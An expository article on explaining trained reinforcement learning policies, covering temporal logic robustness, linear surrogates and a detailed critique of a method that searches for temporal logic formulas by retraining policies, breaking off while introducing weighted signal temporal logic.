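# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with temporal logic and linear surrogates

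## Reinforcement learning policies, temporal logic and linear surrogates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and people can't tell what it will do by looking at its parameters. Methods for explaining a trained policy restate it in a form people can read. Some describe what the policy achieves and avoids over a whole run, using a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Others fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy's choices state by state. The simplest surrogate is linear, which means it uses a weighted sum of the quantities that make up the state.

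People want policies explained for different reasons. *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023) mentions a passenger who wants to know why a self-driving car suddenly stopped, and an engineer who must verify that a navigation policy meets its specification. Because the passenger is asking about one moment and the engineer about every run, an explanation that satisfies one may be of little use to the other.

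### Policies, trajectories and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in a state s, moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

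A state is usually a list of numbers, called features. In CartPole, for example, a small control task, a cart must keep a pole upright. The *Cart Pole* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, lists four features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force.

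A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, a = π(s). A stochastic policy gives every action a probability, π(a | s), and the agent draws its action from that distribution. The difference matters when explaining a policy. If two policies push left in some state with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99, both have the same most likely action there, but only the second strongly favors it. Recorded runs are a poor guide to how strongly a policy favors an action, so Yuasa and colleagues assume access to the policy itself and read the probabilities from it.

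One run of a policy yields a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent passes through together with the actions it takes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product. When the agent sees the full state, the product is

π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Half of these factors come from the policy and half from the environment. The same policy therefore produces different trajectories in a different environment, and knowing π completely is not enough to predict where the agent will end up.

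The return of a run is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1. The goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return. Work on surrogates often uses two related quantities, the action value and the advantage. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The advantage of a is Q(s, a) minus the expected return from following the policy from s. In a state where all the advantages are close to zero, the choice of action has little effect on the expected return.

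A policy's return gives little information about how the agent behaves. An agent that stays well clear of a hazard may collect exactly the same total reward as one that passes close to it.

### Explaining a policy after training

Intrinsic explainability means training a readable policy from the start, by restricting the agent to a small decision tree, a set of rules or a short program. Post-hoc methods instead explain a policy that was already trained without regard to readability, called the target policy. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 54 works that learn a policy in an understandable form and 34 that fit an understandable surrogate to an opaque policy. Some of the 54 works aimed for performance, with readability as a by-product.

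A restricted policy is its own explanation, but the restriction may reduce return. A post-hoc method leaves the target policy and its performance unchanged, but the explanation is separate from the policy and can describe it incorrectly. Post-hoc work, unlike intrinsic work, therefore needs some measure of fidelity, the agreement between surrogate and target policy.

Explanations also differ in scope. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, makes the common distinction between global methods, which explain an agent's overall pattern of behaviour, and local methods, which explain a specific decision, such as why the agent took one action rather than another. The two overlap, because a surrogate for the whole policy can also be given a single state and used to trace how it reaches its output. For this reason, Saulières classifies surrogates as explanations of the policy and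 treats explanations of single actions as derived from them.

### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a tool for verifying computer programs. Its smallest units are atomic predicates, basic statements that are true or false of a single state. Yuasa and colleagues write them as f(s) < c, where f computes a number from the state and c is a threshold, as in "the distance to the goal is below 1". The ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates into larger formulas, and temporal operators add the dimension of time:

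- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("globally"): φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) illustrates the operators with a robot in an office building. The robot must visit two offices repeatedly, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and go to the break room at least once. The conference room rule uses G, and the break room rule uses F. The rule for each office combines them as G F office, meaning that at every moment, a visit to that office is still to come.

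LTL doesn't quite fit this use, because it was originally defined for runs that never end, whereas an episode in a simulator stops. On a finite trajectory, the last formula, G F office, means only that the robot is in the office at the final step, and F can be false merely because the episode was too short. Formulas that explain policies tend to be simpler than the office example. Yuasa and colleagues look for explanations of the form F(task) ∧ G(constraint), where ∧ means "and". Such a formula means that the agent eventually achieves something and respects some condition throughout.

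Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, extends LTL to real-valued signals in continuous time and attaches a time interval to each operator. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals via STL-Guided Stein Variational* (2026) contains a typical formula, F[0,5] goal ∧ G[0,5] safe, which requires the robot to reach its goal within five seconds and stay in the safe region for the full five seconds. Yuasa and colleagues already build their LTL predicates from real numbers, so in this field the two logics differ in practice mostly in STL's time intervals.

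### From true or false to a number

The robustness value measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. A true-or-false result gives a search algorithm little guidance because it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a total failure. Yuasa and colleagues give the robustness rules for finite trajectories, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for predicates with "at least".

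| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| f(s) < c | c − f(s) |
| f(s) ≥ c | f(s) − c |
| not φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the minimum of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the maximum of the two values |
| G φ | the minimum of φ over all steps |
| F φ | the maximum of φ over all steps |

The temporal rules follow from the logical ones. "Globally" is an "and" over the steps of the trajectory, so it takes the minimum, and "eventually" is an "or" over them, so it takes the maximum. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) notes that a trajectory satisfies the formula if the value is strictly positive and violates it if the value is strictly negative. If the value is zero, the formula may be true or false. For example, at a distance of exactly 1, "below 1" is false and "at least 1" is true, but both have the value 0.

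For example, an agent might make four observations on its way to a goal, with a hazard near its path. Its task is to come within a distance of 1 of the goal, and its constraint is to stay at least 0.8 away from the hazard.

| Step | Distance to goal | Value of "below 1" | Distance to hazard | Value of "at least 0.8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
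| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.2 |

The value of "Eventually within 1 of the goal" is the largest number in the third column, 0.6, so the agent completes the task. The value of "Globally at least 0.8 from the hazard" is the smallest number in the last column, −0.3. The value of the conjunction is the smaller of the two, −0.3, so the trajectory violates the formula.

Small changes to the formula can change whether a trajectory satisfies it. If the safety condition moves inside the "eventually", the formula requires only some step at which the agent is both near the goal and clear of the hazard. The smaller of the two values at each step is −4, −2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the maximum of these is 0.6, so the same trajectory now satisfies the formula. Applying the safety condition only to steps 2 and 3 has the same effect, because its value is then 0.4. Anyone who reads such a formula as an explanation has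 to read it closely, because "reaches the goal and is always safe" looks similar to "is safe when it reaches the goal", and only the second, weaker statement is true of this agent.

Minimum and maximum also have a drawback, which is that the value −0.3 depends on only one predicate at one step and ignores the rest of the trajectory. If the agent had failed the task, coming no closer than 1.3 to the goal, the conjunction would still have the value −0.3. Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, attach weights to the parts of a formula so that parts with higher weights influence the overall value more. They arrange the computation as a neural network so that an ordinary training algorithm can learn the weights. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses such weighted formulas to describe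 what a robot policy does.

### Linear surrogates

A surrogate instead models the policy's individual choices. To fit one, a researcher runs the target policy, records the states it visits and the action it takes in each, and adjusts a simpler model until its outputs match those actions. Decision trees are the most common form of surrogate in Saulières's survey, with 17 works. The survey has no separate heading for linear models, but they appear within other forms, such as trees that test a weighted sum of features at each branch.

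For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, the linear surrogate is

a = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

where the f's are the features of the state, the w's are weights and b is a constant. When there are only two actions, the same sum serves as a score, and its sign decides: push right if the score is positive, left if it is negative. The states with score zero form the decision boundary, which for a linear model is always flat, a straight line with two features and a plane with three. Logistic regression turns the score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so it can imitate a stochastic policy as well. With more than two actions, softmax regression gives each action its own set of weights and favours the action with the highest score.

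Plain imitation, or behavioural cloning, trains the surrogate to match all recorded choices with equal weight. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) point out that in financial trading, prices barely move most of the time, so it hardly matters whether the agent buys then, while most of the profit depends on a few instants. A linear model cannot copy every choice, but it should get those instants right. Their algorithm therefore trains a softmax regression with an objective that rewards actions with a high advantage under the target policy and penalises the squared difference between the surrogate's and the target's action probabilities.

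They tested it on a pendulum task with 100 actions, designed so that different actions could have the same physical effect. Cloning alone came close to the target policy's return. Adding the advantage term raised the mean return and reduced its variance over six random seeds, because training no longer requires one particular action when several are equivalent. On a second control task, where small errors do little harm, cloning was enough.

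### Reading the weights

Suppose a linear surrogate for CartPole gives the cart's position a weight of 0.2 and the pole's angle, in radians, a weight of 2, and a positive score means a push to the right. Each weight is the change in the score when its feature increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Moving the cart one unit to the right therefore adds 0.2 to the score, as does tilting the pole another 0.1 radians to the right. If the surrogate is a logistic model, adding 0.2 to the score multiplies the odds of a push to the right by e^0.2, or about 1.22.

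The angle's weight is ten times the position's, but this does not mean the angle matters ten times as much, because a variable's effect on the score also depends on how much it varies. According to Gymnasium, the position can range from −4.8 to 4.8, while the angle stays within about 0.418 radians on either side. If the position typically varies by 1 over the states the policy visits and the angle by 0.05, then the position shifts the score by 0.2 and the angle by only 0.1, so the position matters more. The weights also depend on the units. If the angle were measured in degrees, its weight would be about 0.035 instead of 2, and the surrogate would make exactly the same choices.

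The standard remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, or to standardise the features before fitting, as Dispoto and colleagues do in their pendulum experiment. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the developers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example using wage data. Trade union membership appears to be the strongest influence on wages when the raw coefficients are compared, but age, experience and education appear strongest after the correction.

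Robustness values have the same weakness. If a formula combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, its robustness is the minimum of two numbers in different units, and the choice of units can determine which is smaller.

Standardising does not help with correlated features. In the wage data, age and experience are strongly correlated. When the guide refits the model on different portions of the data, their coefficients change sign, and whenever one is positive the other is negative, so neither sign means much on its own. A control policy can easily create such correlations because it keeps reacting to one feature by changing another, and the surrogate is fitted only to the resulting states.

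The weights of a linear surrogate may also reflect the limits of the linear model rather than the policy it approximates. In the trading experiment of Dispoto and colleagues, the target policy used an ensemble of decision trees with many features of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The surrogate's weights amounted to a simple rule: buy when the volume on offer at the best buying price exceeds the volume at the best selling price, and sell short in the opposite case. Dispoto and colleagues conclude that the agent learned this rule. Yet the trees' own importance scores were high for most of the features, so the rule may be only the part of the policy that a linear model can express. The surrogate performed satisfactorily next to the target policy, which shows that the rule captures much of what made the policy profitable (in a market without transaction costs),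 but not that the policy follows the rule.

A single linear model cannot represent some policies. For example, an agent that brakes when its speed is too low for a manoeuvre or too high for safety, and accelerates in between, changes its action twice along one feature, but the sign of a weighted sum can change only once along that feature. To keep the weights readable, researchers can divide the state space into regions and fit a linear model in each, or fit one around a single state and make no claim about the rest. Researchers can also explain the shape of a linear boundary, which some methods place using Shapley values, which divide an output among the features that produced it.

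### Behaviour over time and choices in a state

A temporal formula describes a policy's behaviour over a whole run, while a linear surrogate describes its action in each state. The formula F(near the goal) ∧ G(clear of the hazard) does not specify which actions the agent takes to satisfy it. Two agents that pass the hazard on opposite sides can both satisfy it, although they take different actions at nearly every step. The linear surrogate gives an action for any state, but whether the agent ever reaches the goal also depends on the transition function, which the weights do not include. *ORCAID* (2026), a paper on rule-based surrogates, similarly describes post-hoc surrogates as emphasising the link between individual states and actions rather than long-term behaviour.

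The gap between the two can be wide in practice. *ReShap* (2026) lets several surrogates act in place of the target policy and reports the percentage of the target's return that each one earns. In a simulated landing task, with a target policy trained by PPO, a common algorithm, logistic regression earned 99.1% of the return. Linear regression scored −258.1% because its errors at individual steps accumulated over the episode until the lander crashed.

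## Finding a temporal logic formula by training a policy for each candidate

A temporal logic formula doesn't specify individual actions, so it can't be compared directly with a policy. In a 2024 paper in *IEEE Control Systems Letters*, Yuasa and colleagues instead train a new policy for each candidate formula, using a reward derived from that formula, and measure how closely the new policy's action probabilities match those of the target policy. The formula whose policy matches most closely becomes the explanation.

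Most earlier methods infer a formula from recorded trajectories. An algorithm takes runs of the target policy and runs of another policy, and looks for the formula that best separates the two sets. The result depends on the other policy. If that policy always crashes and the target never does, "never crashes" separates the sets perfectly, even though it may be an unimportant fact about the target. Some methods need only runs of the target, but Yuasa and colleagues consider these biased too, because the result depends on which runs were recorded.

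### The candidate formulas

All candidates have the form F(task) ∧ G(constraint). A person first chooses N atomic predicates, and the task and constraint each combine some of them, negated or not, in at most two clauses. Each can be in conjunctive normal form, where "or" connects the predicates inside a clause and "and" connects the clauses, or in disjunctive normal form, where "and" and "or" are swapped.

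The search algorithm stores each formula as a string of 3N + 2 bits:

- N bits for negation (1 means "not");
- N bits that place each predicate in the task (0) or the constraint (1);
- N bits that place each predicate in clause one (0) or clause two (1) of its half;
- two bits for the normal form of each half (0 for conjunctive, 1 for disjunctive).

In a parking task, for example, the predicates might be "near the goal", "near the other vehicle" and "near a wall", in that order. The formula F(goal) ∧ G(not other vehicle and not wall) is encoded as 011 011 001 00. The string 011 011 000 01 gives the same formula. In this second string, both negated predicates are in one clause and the constraint is in disjunctive normal form, where "and" connects the predicates inside a clause.

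Each half must contain at least one predicate, and no bit can exclude a predicate from the formula. Every candidate therefore contains all N predicates, whether or not the policy responds to them.

Three predicates give 96 different formulas, as Yuasa and colleagues report for their parking task. They report 640 for the four predicates in their capture-the-flag game, but the definition allows 1,408, because each of the 16 choices of negation can be combined with 88 ways to divide the predicates between the halves and connect them (64 with three predicates in one half and one in the other, 24 with two in each). Five predicates would give 15,360.

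### From a formula to a policy

A training algorithm needs a reward at every step, but a formula is true or false of a whole run. Yuasa and colleagues therefore use standard software such as Spot to convert each formula into an automaton, which tracks how much of the formula the agent has satisfied so far. For F(task) ∧ G(constraint), three automaton states are enough: the task is still open, the task is done, or the agent has broken the constraint. The last is called a trap state because the automaton can never leave it. The policy receives the automaton's state as an extra input, so the agent can act differently before and after completing the task.

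Every transition between automaton states has a condition, and the robustness value of that condition supplies the reward. In the sparse version, the reward is

- 0 if the automaton stays in the same state;
- minus the robustness value of the condition if the automaton moves to a trap state;
- plus the robustness value of the condition for any other move.

The agent in the earlier example must come within 1 of a goal and stay at least 0.8 away from a hazard. At step 1, its distance to the hazard is 0.5. The condition for entering the trap state is a distance below 0.8, which has a value of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent receives a reward of −0.3. It receives nothing after that, even though it reaches the goal at step 2. If it had stayed at least 0.8 away from the hazard at step 1, it would have received 0.4 for reaching the goal.

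With sparse rewards, an agent far from its goal gets no information about which way to go. The dense version also gives a reward when the automaton stays in the same state. This reward is a fraction β of the robustness value of the transition closest to being satisfied, excluding transitions to trap states. At step 0, the agent is 5 away from the goal and the robustness value is −4, so with β = 0.1 the agent receives −0.4. This penalty shrinks as the agent approaches the goal. Yuasa and colleagues use sparse rewards for capture-the-flag and dense rewards for parking.

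Training on a formula's degree of satisfaction predates the work of Yuasa and colleagues. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) used it to avoid designing and tuning reward functions by hand, and Li and other colleagues published the automaton version in 2019. Those papers start with a formula and train a policy to satisfy it, while Yuasa and colleagues start with a policy and look for a formula that could have produced it.

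Several different policies can be optimal for the same formula, so the method trains more than one for each candidate and keeps one. In the paper's text, it keeps the policy with the highest entropy (the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly over the actions), but in the pseudocode it keeps the policy that best matches the target. The difference matters because the pseudocode's rule judges every formula by whichever training run happened to match the target best.

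Some formulas are impossible to satisfy. One capture-the-flag candidate was impossible because it required the agent to be next to its opponent and on the opponent's flag at every step, and the agent never starts on the flag. Training on such a formula still produces a policy, which might resemble the target by accident. Yuasa and colleagues therefore run each trained policy for 200 episodes and discard the formula unless the average return exceeds 0.05. The return for the impossible formula settled below zero. This filter can't distinguish impossible formulas from ones hard to learn, so it may also discard a correct formula after a failed training run.

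### Scoring a candidate

Scoring a formula by the share of the target policy's runs that satisfy it would be simpler and need no extra training, but it would favour formulas that require very little. For example, a robot that starts clear of the hazard satisfies "eventually at the goal or clear of the hazard" without ever moving. Such formulas connect the predicates with "or", and Yuasa and colleagues call them "catch-all" explanations. Almost any policy satisfies a catch-all formula in every run, so no stricter and more informative formula can score higher.

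Training on the formula is meant to expose the difference. A robot rewarded for being either at the goal or clear of the hazard has no reason to go anywhere, so its actions should differ from those of a robot heading for the goal.

To compare the candidate's policy π_φ with the target policy π_tar in a state s, Yuasa and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

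D(s) = Σₐ π_φ(a | s) · ln( π_φ(a | s) / π_tar(a | s) )

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. It becomes large if the candidate's policy often takes actions that the target almost never takes. The overall score is a weighted average of D(s) over 5,000 randomly sampled states, excluding trap states, and the formula with the lowest average wins. Before normalisation, the weight of a state is

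1 − H(s) / H_max

where H(s) is the entropy of the target's action probabilities in that state and H_max is the highest possible entropy, which occurs when all actions are equally likely. States in which the target is sure of its choice therefore count most.

Here are two states with two actions each, and a candidate whose policy differs from the target in both:

| State | Target's probabilities | Candidate's probabilities | Weight before normalisation | Divergence |
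|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.084 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0 | 0.637 |

In state A, the target's entropy is 0.098 and the maximum for two actions is ln 2, or 0.693, so the weight is 1 − 0.098/0.693 ≈ 0.86. In state B, the entropy equals the maximum, so the weight is 0. After normalisation the weights are 1 and 0, so state B does not affect the score, which is 0.084. A plain average would have been 0.361, mostly because of state B.

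The weighting is reasonable because if the target has no preference in state B, a policy that always takes the same action there does not contradict it. But the weighting also discards information. In arguing for access to the policy, Yuasa and colleagues point out that an agent's lack of a strong preference in some state could help to tell possible explanations apart. If a formula makes one action clearly better in state B and the target is indifferent there, that is some evidence against the formula, but the score does not include it.

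### The search

Training policies for every formula takes a lot of compute, so Yuasa and colleagues use a greedy local search. Two formulas are neighbours if their strings differ in one bit, which gives each string up to 14 neighbours with four predicates and 11 with three. Flipping a bit may negate a predicate, move it to the other half or to the other clause, or change the normal form of one half. A series of flips can turn any formula in the class into any other.

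1. The search starts from a random formula.
2. It trains and scores policies for all the neighbours, and moves to the best one if that improves on the current formula.
3. If no neighbour is better, an expansion step adds more candidates by flipping the two normal-form bits of each neighbour.
4. If this doesn't help either, an extension step takes the best of the neighbours, although they score worse than the current formula, and examines their neighbours in turn. It does this for up to three of them.
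5. The search stops when the extension step also fails, or after ten moves.

The whole procedure then restarts from other random formulas, and the best result over all restarts is the explanation.

Two of the ten capture-the-flag searches succeeded, and one of them would have failed without the extension step. That search had reached a formula with a divergence of 9.95 × 10⁻⁶, and neither its neighbours nor the expansion step produced a better one. The extension step examined the neighbours of two other formulas without success, then found the formula on which the target had been trained among the neighbours of a third. Its divergence was 8.00 × 10⁻⁸.

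### Capture-the-flag

The game takes place on a 10 × 10 grid with one blue and one red agent, which can stay in place or move in four directions. When the agents are next to each other, the red agent dies with a probability of 75% if they are in blue territory, and the blue agent dies with the same probability if they are in red territory. The game ends when either agent captures the other's flag or the blue agent dies. The red agent follows a fixed rule of going to the border of its own territory and patrolling there, but it takes a random action a quarter of the time.

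The policy to be explained is blue's. The four predicates are "blue is at the red flag", "red is at the blue flag", "blue is next to red" and "blue is in its own territory". Yuasa and colleagues trained this policy on a formula made from these predicates, so they knew the right answer in advance. The formula requires that blue eventually reach the red flag while red is not at the blue flag, and that blue be in its own territory whenever it is next to red.

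Two of the ten searches found this formula, after evaluating 52 and 65 candidates, or 8.13% and 10.2% of the reported 640. The other eight evaluated between 6.56% and 11.4%. The table shows the correct formula and three of the wrong ones.

| Search | Eventually | Always | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | blue is at the red flag and red is not at the blue flag | blue is not next to red, or is in its own territory | 8.00 × 10⁻⁸ |
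| 6 | blue is at the red flag | blue is not next to red, or blue is outside its own territory and red is not at the blue flag | 7.42 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | blue is at the red flag or red is not at the blue flag | blue is not next to red, or is in its own territory | 5.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | blue is not next to red, or red is not at the blue flag | blue is in its own territory or at the red flag | 8.52 × 10⁻⁵ |

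The formula found by search 2 shows the advantage of the score over a simple count of satisfying runs. It has "or" where the correct formula has "and", which makes the task trivial because red spends its time at its own border and is hardly ever at the blue flag. Every run that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies this one, so a count could never rank it lower, but its divergence is 74 times that of the correct formula.

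It is odd, though, that search 2 ended there. Changing "or" to "and" in the task takes a single bit, so the correct formula was a neighbour of the one it returned. The search may have used up its ten moves before it could examine that neighbour. If it did examine it, the policy it trained for the correct formula must have scored worse or failed the filter, which would mean that a formula's score depends considerably on the luck of the training run.

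The formula found by search 6 lets blue be next to red only when blue is outside its own territory, which is where the correct formula forbids it. Yuasa and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as close to the correct formula and consistent with the rules of the game. They suggest that it reflects blue's incentive to avoid red outside blue territory and to fight inside it, which is the opposite of what the formula means. The divergence is probably low because a blue agent that wants the flag avoids red anyway, since it is likely to die if they meet in red territory. The constraint then rarely affects what blue does, so comparing actions provides little information about it. A person who read this explanation would still have a false belief about when the agent is willing to fight.

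Yuasa and colleagues call the formula from search 6 the second-best result, but the formula from search 8 has a lower divergence. The search 8 formula's task is only that blue leaves its own territory at some point. Its constraint is that either red is not at the blue flag, or blue is at the red flag and not next to red. This constraint is almost always satisfied because of where red patrols. The formula is close to a catch-all and does not even require blue to capture the flag. Training a policy for each candidate therefore makes catch-all explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

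As a baseline, Yuasa and colleagues flipped random bits until they reached the correct formula. Over 10,000 repetitions, this random walk covered an average of 65.7% of the 640 candidates, and they conclude that searches 1 and 5 were about six times as efficient. That comparison leaves out the eight searches that failed. All ten searches together evaluated 529 candidates, counting repeats, which is 83% of the total, or about 41% per success. By this measure, the greedy search is about 1.6 times as efficient as the random walk. However, the random walk can stop only if the correct formula is already known, while the greedy search has a stopping rule that doesn't require it.

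### Parking and navigation

The parking task has continuous states and actions. A car must reach a parking space by controlling its steering and acceleration, while another vehicle drives past in a straight line at randomly changing speeds. The predicates are "within 1 of the goal", "within 3 of the other vehicle" and "within 4 of a wall". The target policy was again trained on a known formula, which requires the car to eventually reach the goal and always keep away from the other vehicle and the walls.

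Three of eight searches found this formula, each after evaluating between 29.2% and 37.5% of the 96 candidates. The random walk needed 66.5% on average. However, all eight searches together required about 257 evaluations, or 268% of the number of candidates. Unless the searches share results, this is far more work than evaluating all 96 formulas once, which would also guarantee finding the best one. Local search makes more sense for larger sets of formulas.

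Two of the other searches returned a formula with a divergence of 4.61 × 10⁻⁴, in which the car eventually comes near the other vehicle and is never near the goal and a wall at the same time. Yuasa and colleagues read it as describing a real failure, since the target sometimes collides with the other vehicle before it can park. The score only weakly supports this reading, because it comes from a policy that earns its reward by approaching the other vehicle, whereas the target collides by accident. The formula may simply be a local optimum of the search.

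In the successful parking searches, the correct formula had a divergence of 0.00. Two neural networks that start from different random weights almost never end up with identical outputs, even after training on the same reward. Unless the 0.00 is a very small number rounded down, it therefore suggests that the candidate's policy was a copy of the target, perhaps because both were trained with the same formula, procedure and random seed. If it was a copy, the experiment shows that the search can reach the right formula and that the score can be used to recognise an identical policy. It would not have tested whether the score can be used to recognise a separately trained policy with the same aims, which is necessary for explaining a policy from outside the laboratory.

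The navigation task also has three predicates, for being near a goal, a hazard and a vase, which give 96 candidate formulas. For a target policy trained on a formula, two searches ended at a divergence of 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ after evaluating 25.0% and 27.1% of the candidates. The formula they returned requires the robot to be away from the vase eventually, and to be always near the goal or clear of the hazard. The first condition is again trivial for a robot that starts away from the vase.

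### A target that was not trained on a formula

In nearly all of these tests, Yuasa and colleagues trained the target policy on a formula from the search space, with the same kind of reward that they then used for the candidates, so a correct answer was certain to exist. In practice, people want to explain policies whose rewards have nothing to do with temporal logic, and there may be no formula of the form F(task) ∧ G(constraint) that describes them well.

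One navigation target, whose reward did not come from a formula, succeeded in only about 60% of its runs. The sensible formula, in which the robot eventually reaches the goal, still had the lowest divergence, at 3.0501 × 10⁻⁴. But a formula in which the robot is eventually *not* at the goal had a divergence of 3.0504 × 10⁻⁴. Two further searches ended at 3.0508 × 10⁻⁴, with a formula in which the robot eventually reaches the goal or the hazard and always avoids the vase.

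The gap between the best two candidates is about 0.01%. Suppose the target takes its preferred action with probability 0.98 in a state with two actions. A divergence of 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ then corresponds to a candidate that takes this action with probability 0.9765. Increasing the divergence from 3.0501 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.0504 × 10⁻⁴ changes that probability by about 0.0000002.

Differences this small can easily be due to chance. Training the same formula again with another random seed gives a somewhat different policy and so a different score. The choice of states adds more noise. If the two candidates' scores came from different samples of 5,000 states, sampling error alone would be as large as the gap unless the divergence varied between states by less than about 1% of its mean. To show that the ranking is real, a researcher would have to repeat the training and sampling many times and check that the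 sensible formula consistently ranks higher.

Even if the ranking held up, the scores would still be a problem. The formula "eventually not at the goal" is true in practically every run because the robot normally starts somewhere else, so a policy trained on it has completed its task before the robot moves. If this policy's actions match the target policy's as well as those of a policy trained to reach the goal, the score hardly measures whether the robot heads for the goal, which is the main thing an explanation should get right.

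One possible reason is that this target differs from all the candidates' policies in the same way. Each candidate's policy is optimised for its own formula, while a target that fails 40% of the time is far from optimal for any of them. This shared difference may hide the differences between the candidates. Yuasa and colleagues list the assumption that the target is near-optimal as a limitation of their method. The best formula for this target also had a higher divergence than the wrong formula that two searches returned for the other navigation target (2.64 × 10⁻⁴). This comparison across targets is rough, but it suggests that none of the candidates fits the weaker policy well. Since the method always returns its best candidate, users need to compare its divergence with a baseline, such as the divergence between two policies trained separately on the same formula.

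### The cost of retraining and the choice of predicates

Every candidate formula requires at least one full training run, and usually several. In capture-the-flag, where one run takes 50,000 time steps, the 529 evaluations add up to about 26 million steps, even with only one policy per formula. That is practical for a small grid game, but not for a target policy that took days to train. Yuasa and colleagues suggest starting each run from a policy trained for a similar formula. This could save a lot of time because neighbouring formulas differ by only one bit, although changing a single bit can also reverse the goal.

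The number of formulas grows exponentially with the number of predicates, so the person choosing the predicates has to be selective, and the explanation can use only those chosen. None of the parking predicates involves speed, for example, so no candidate could describe a car that had learned to slow down whenever the other vehicle came close. The thresholds are also fixed, so a car that never comes within 10 of a wall would get the same constraint, "never within 4 of a wall", as a car that keeps a distance of 5. Yuasa and colleagues warn that unsuitable predicates can make the explanations unreliable, and that many irrelevant ones can make the search infeasible. They suggest selecting predicates automatically as a possible improvement.

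Irrelevant predicates can also mislead the reader, because every formula has to include all the predicates. Red is hardly ever at the blue flag, whatever blue does, yet even the correct capture-the-flag formula includes the condition that red is not there. Readers may easily conclude that blue is guarding its own flag, because nothing in the formula shows which conditions shape the policy and which are there only because every predicate must be included. The same group's later neural method, in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, can drop predicates.

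## Learning a weighted temporal logic formula from a robot's trajectories

Training a new policy for every candidate formula is slow, and the resulting explanation has to include every predicate. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran avoid both problems in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, which *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted in January 2026. They train a small neural network, TLNet, to distinguish runs of the target policy from runs of a robot that moves at random. The network's weights are also the weights of a temporal logic formula, which is the explanation. Training takes about two to three minutes, and TLNet can drop predicates that don't help.

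The same group criticised methods of this kind in 2024 because a formula that separates two sets of runs depends on both sets. How much TLNet's formulas reveal about the target policy therefore depends on what a random robot does.

### Weights in temporal logic

TLNet's formulas are written in weighted signal temporal logic (weighted STL), which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020) introduced in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* for tasks with conflicting requirements. In one of their examples, a car must reach a point within seven time steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area. The blocked area lies across the lane, so the car must either leave the lane or enter the blocked area, and the planner needs the relative importance of these two rules. Weighted STL attaches a positive number to each part of an "and" or an "or", and to each time step under "globally"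 or "eventually".

The weights change a formula's robustness value but not whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. Mehdipour and colleagues therefore require the weighted robustness value to have the same sign as the unweighted one, a property they call soundness.

Researchers have proposed several rules for combining weights with values, and the same weight can have opposite effects under different rules. Suppose a trajectory satisfies each part of an "and" with a value of 0.4, and the parts have weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

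- Mehdipour and colleagues multiply the value of a satisfied part by one minus its weight and take the minimum. The products are 0.1 and 0.3, so the part with the larger weight decides the result.
- *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) multiplies by the weight itself. The products are 0.3 and 0.1, so the part with the smaller weight decides.
- Yan and Julius take a weighted average, which is 0.4 whatever the weights are.

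TLNet uses the averaging rule. For parts with values r₁, r₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the soft minimum is

Σ wᵢ rᵢ e^(−rᵢ/σ) / Σ wᵢ e^(−rᵢ/σ)

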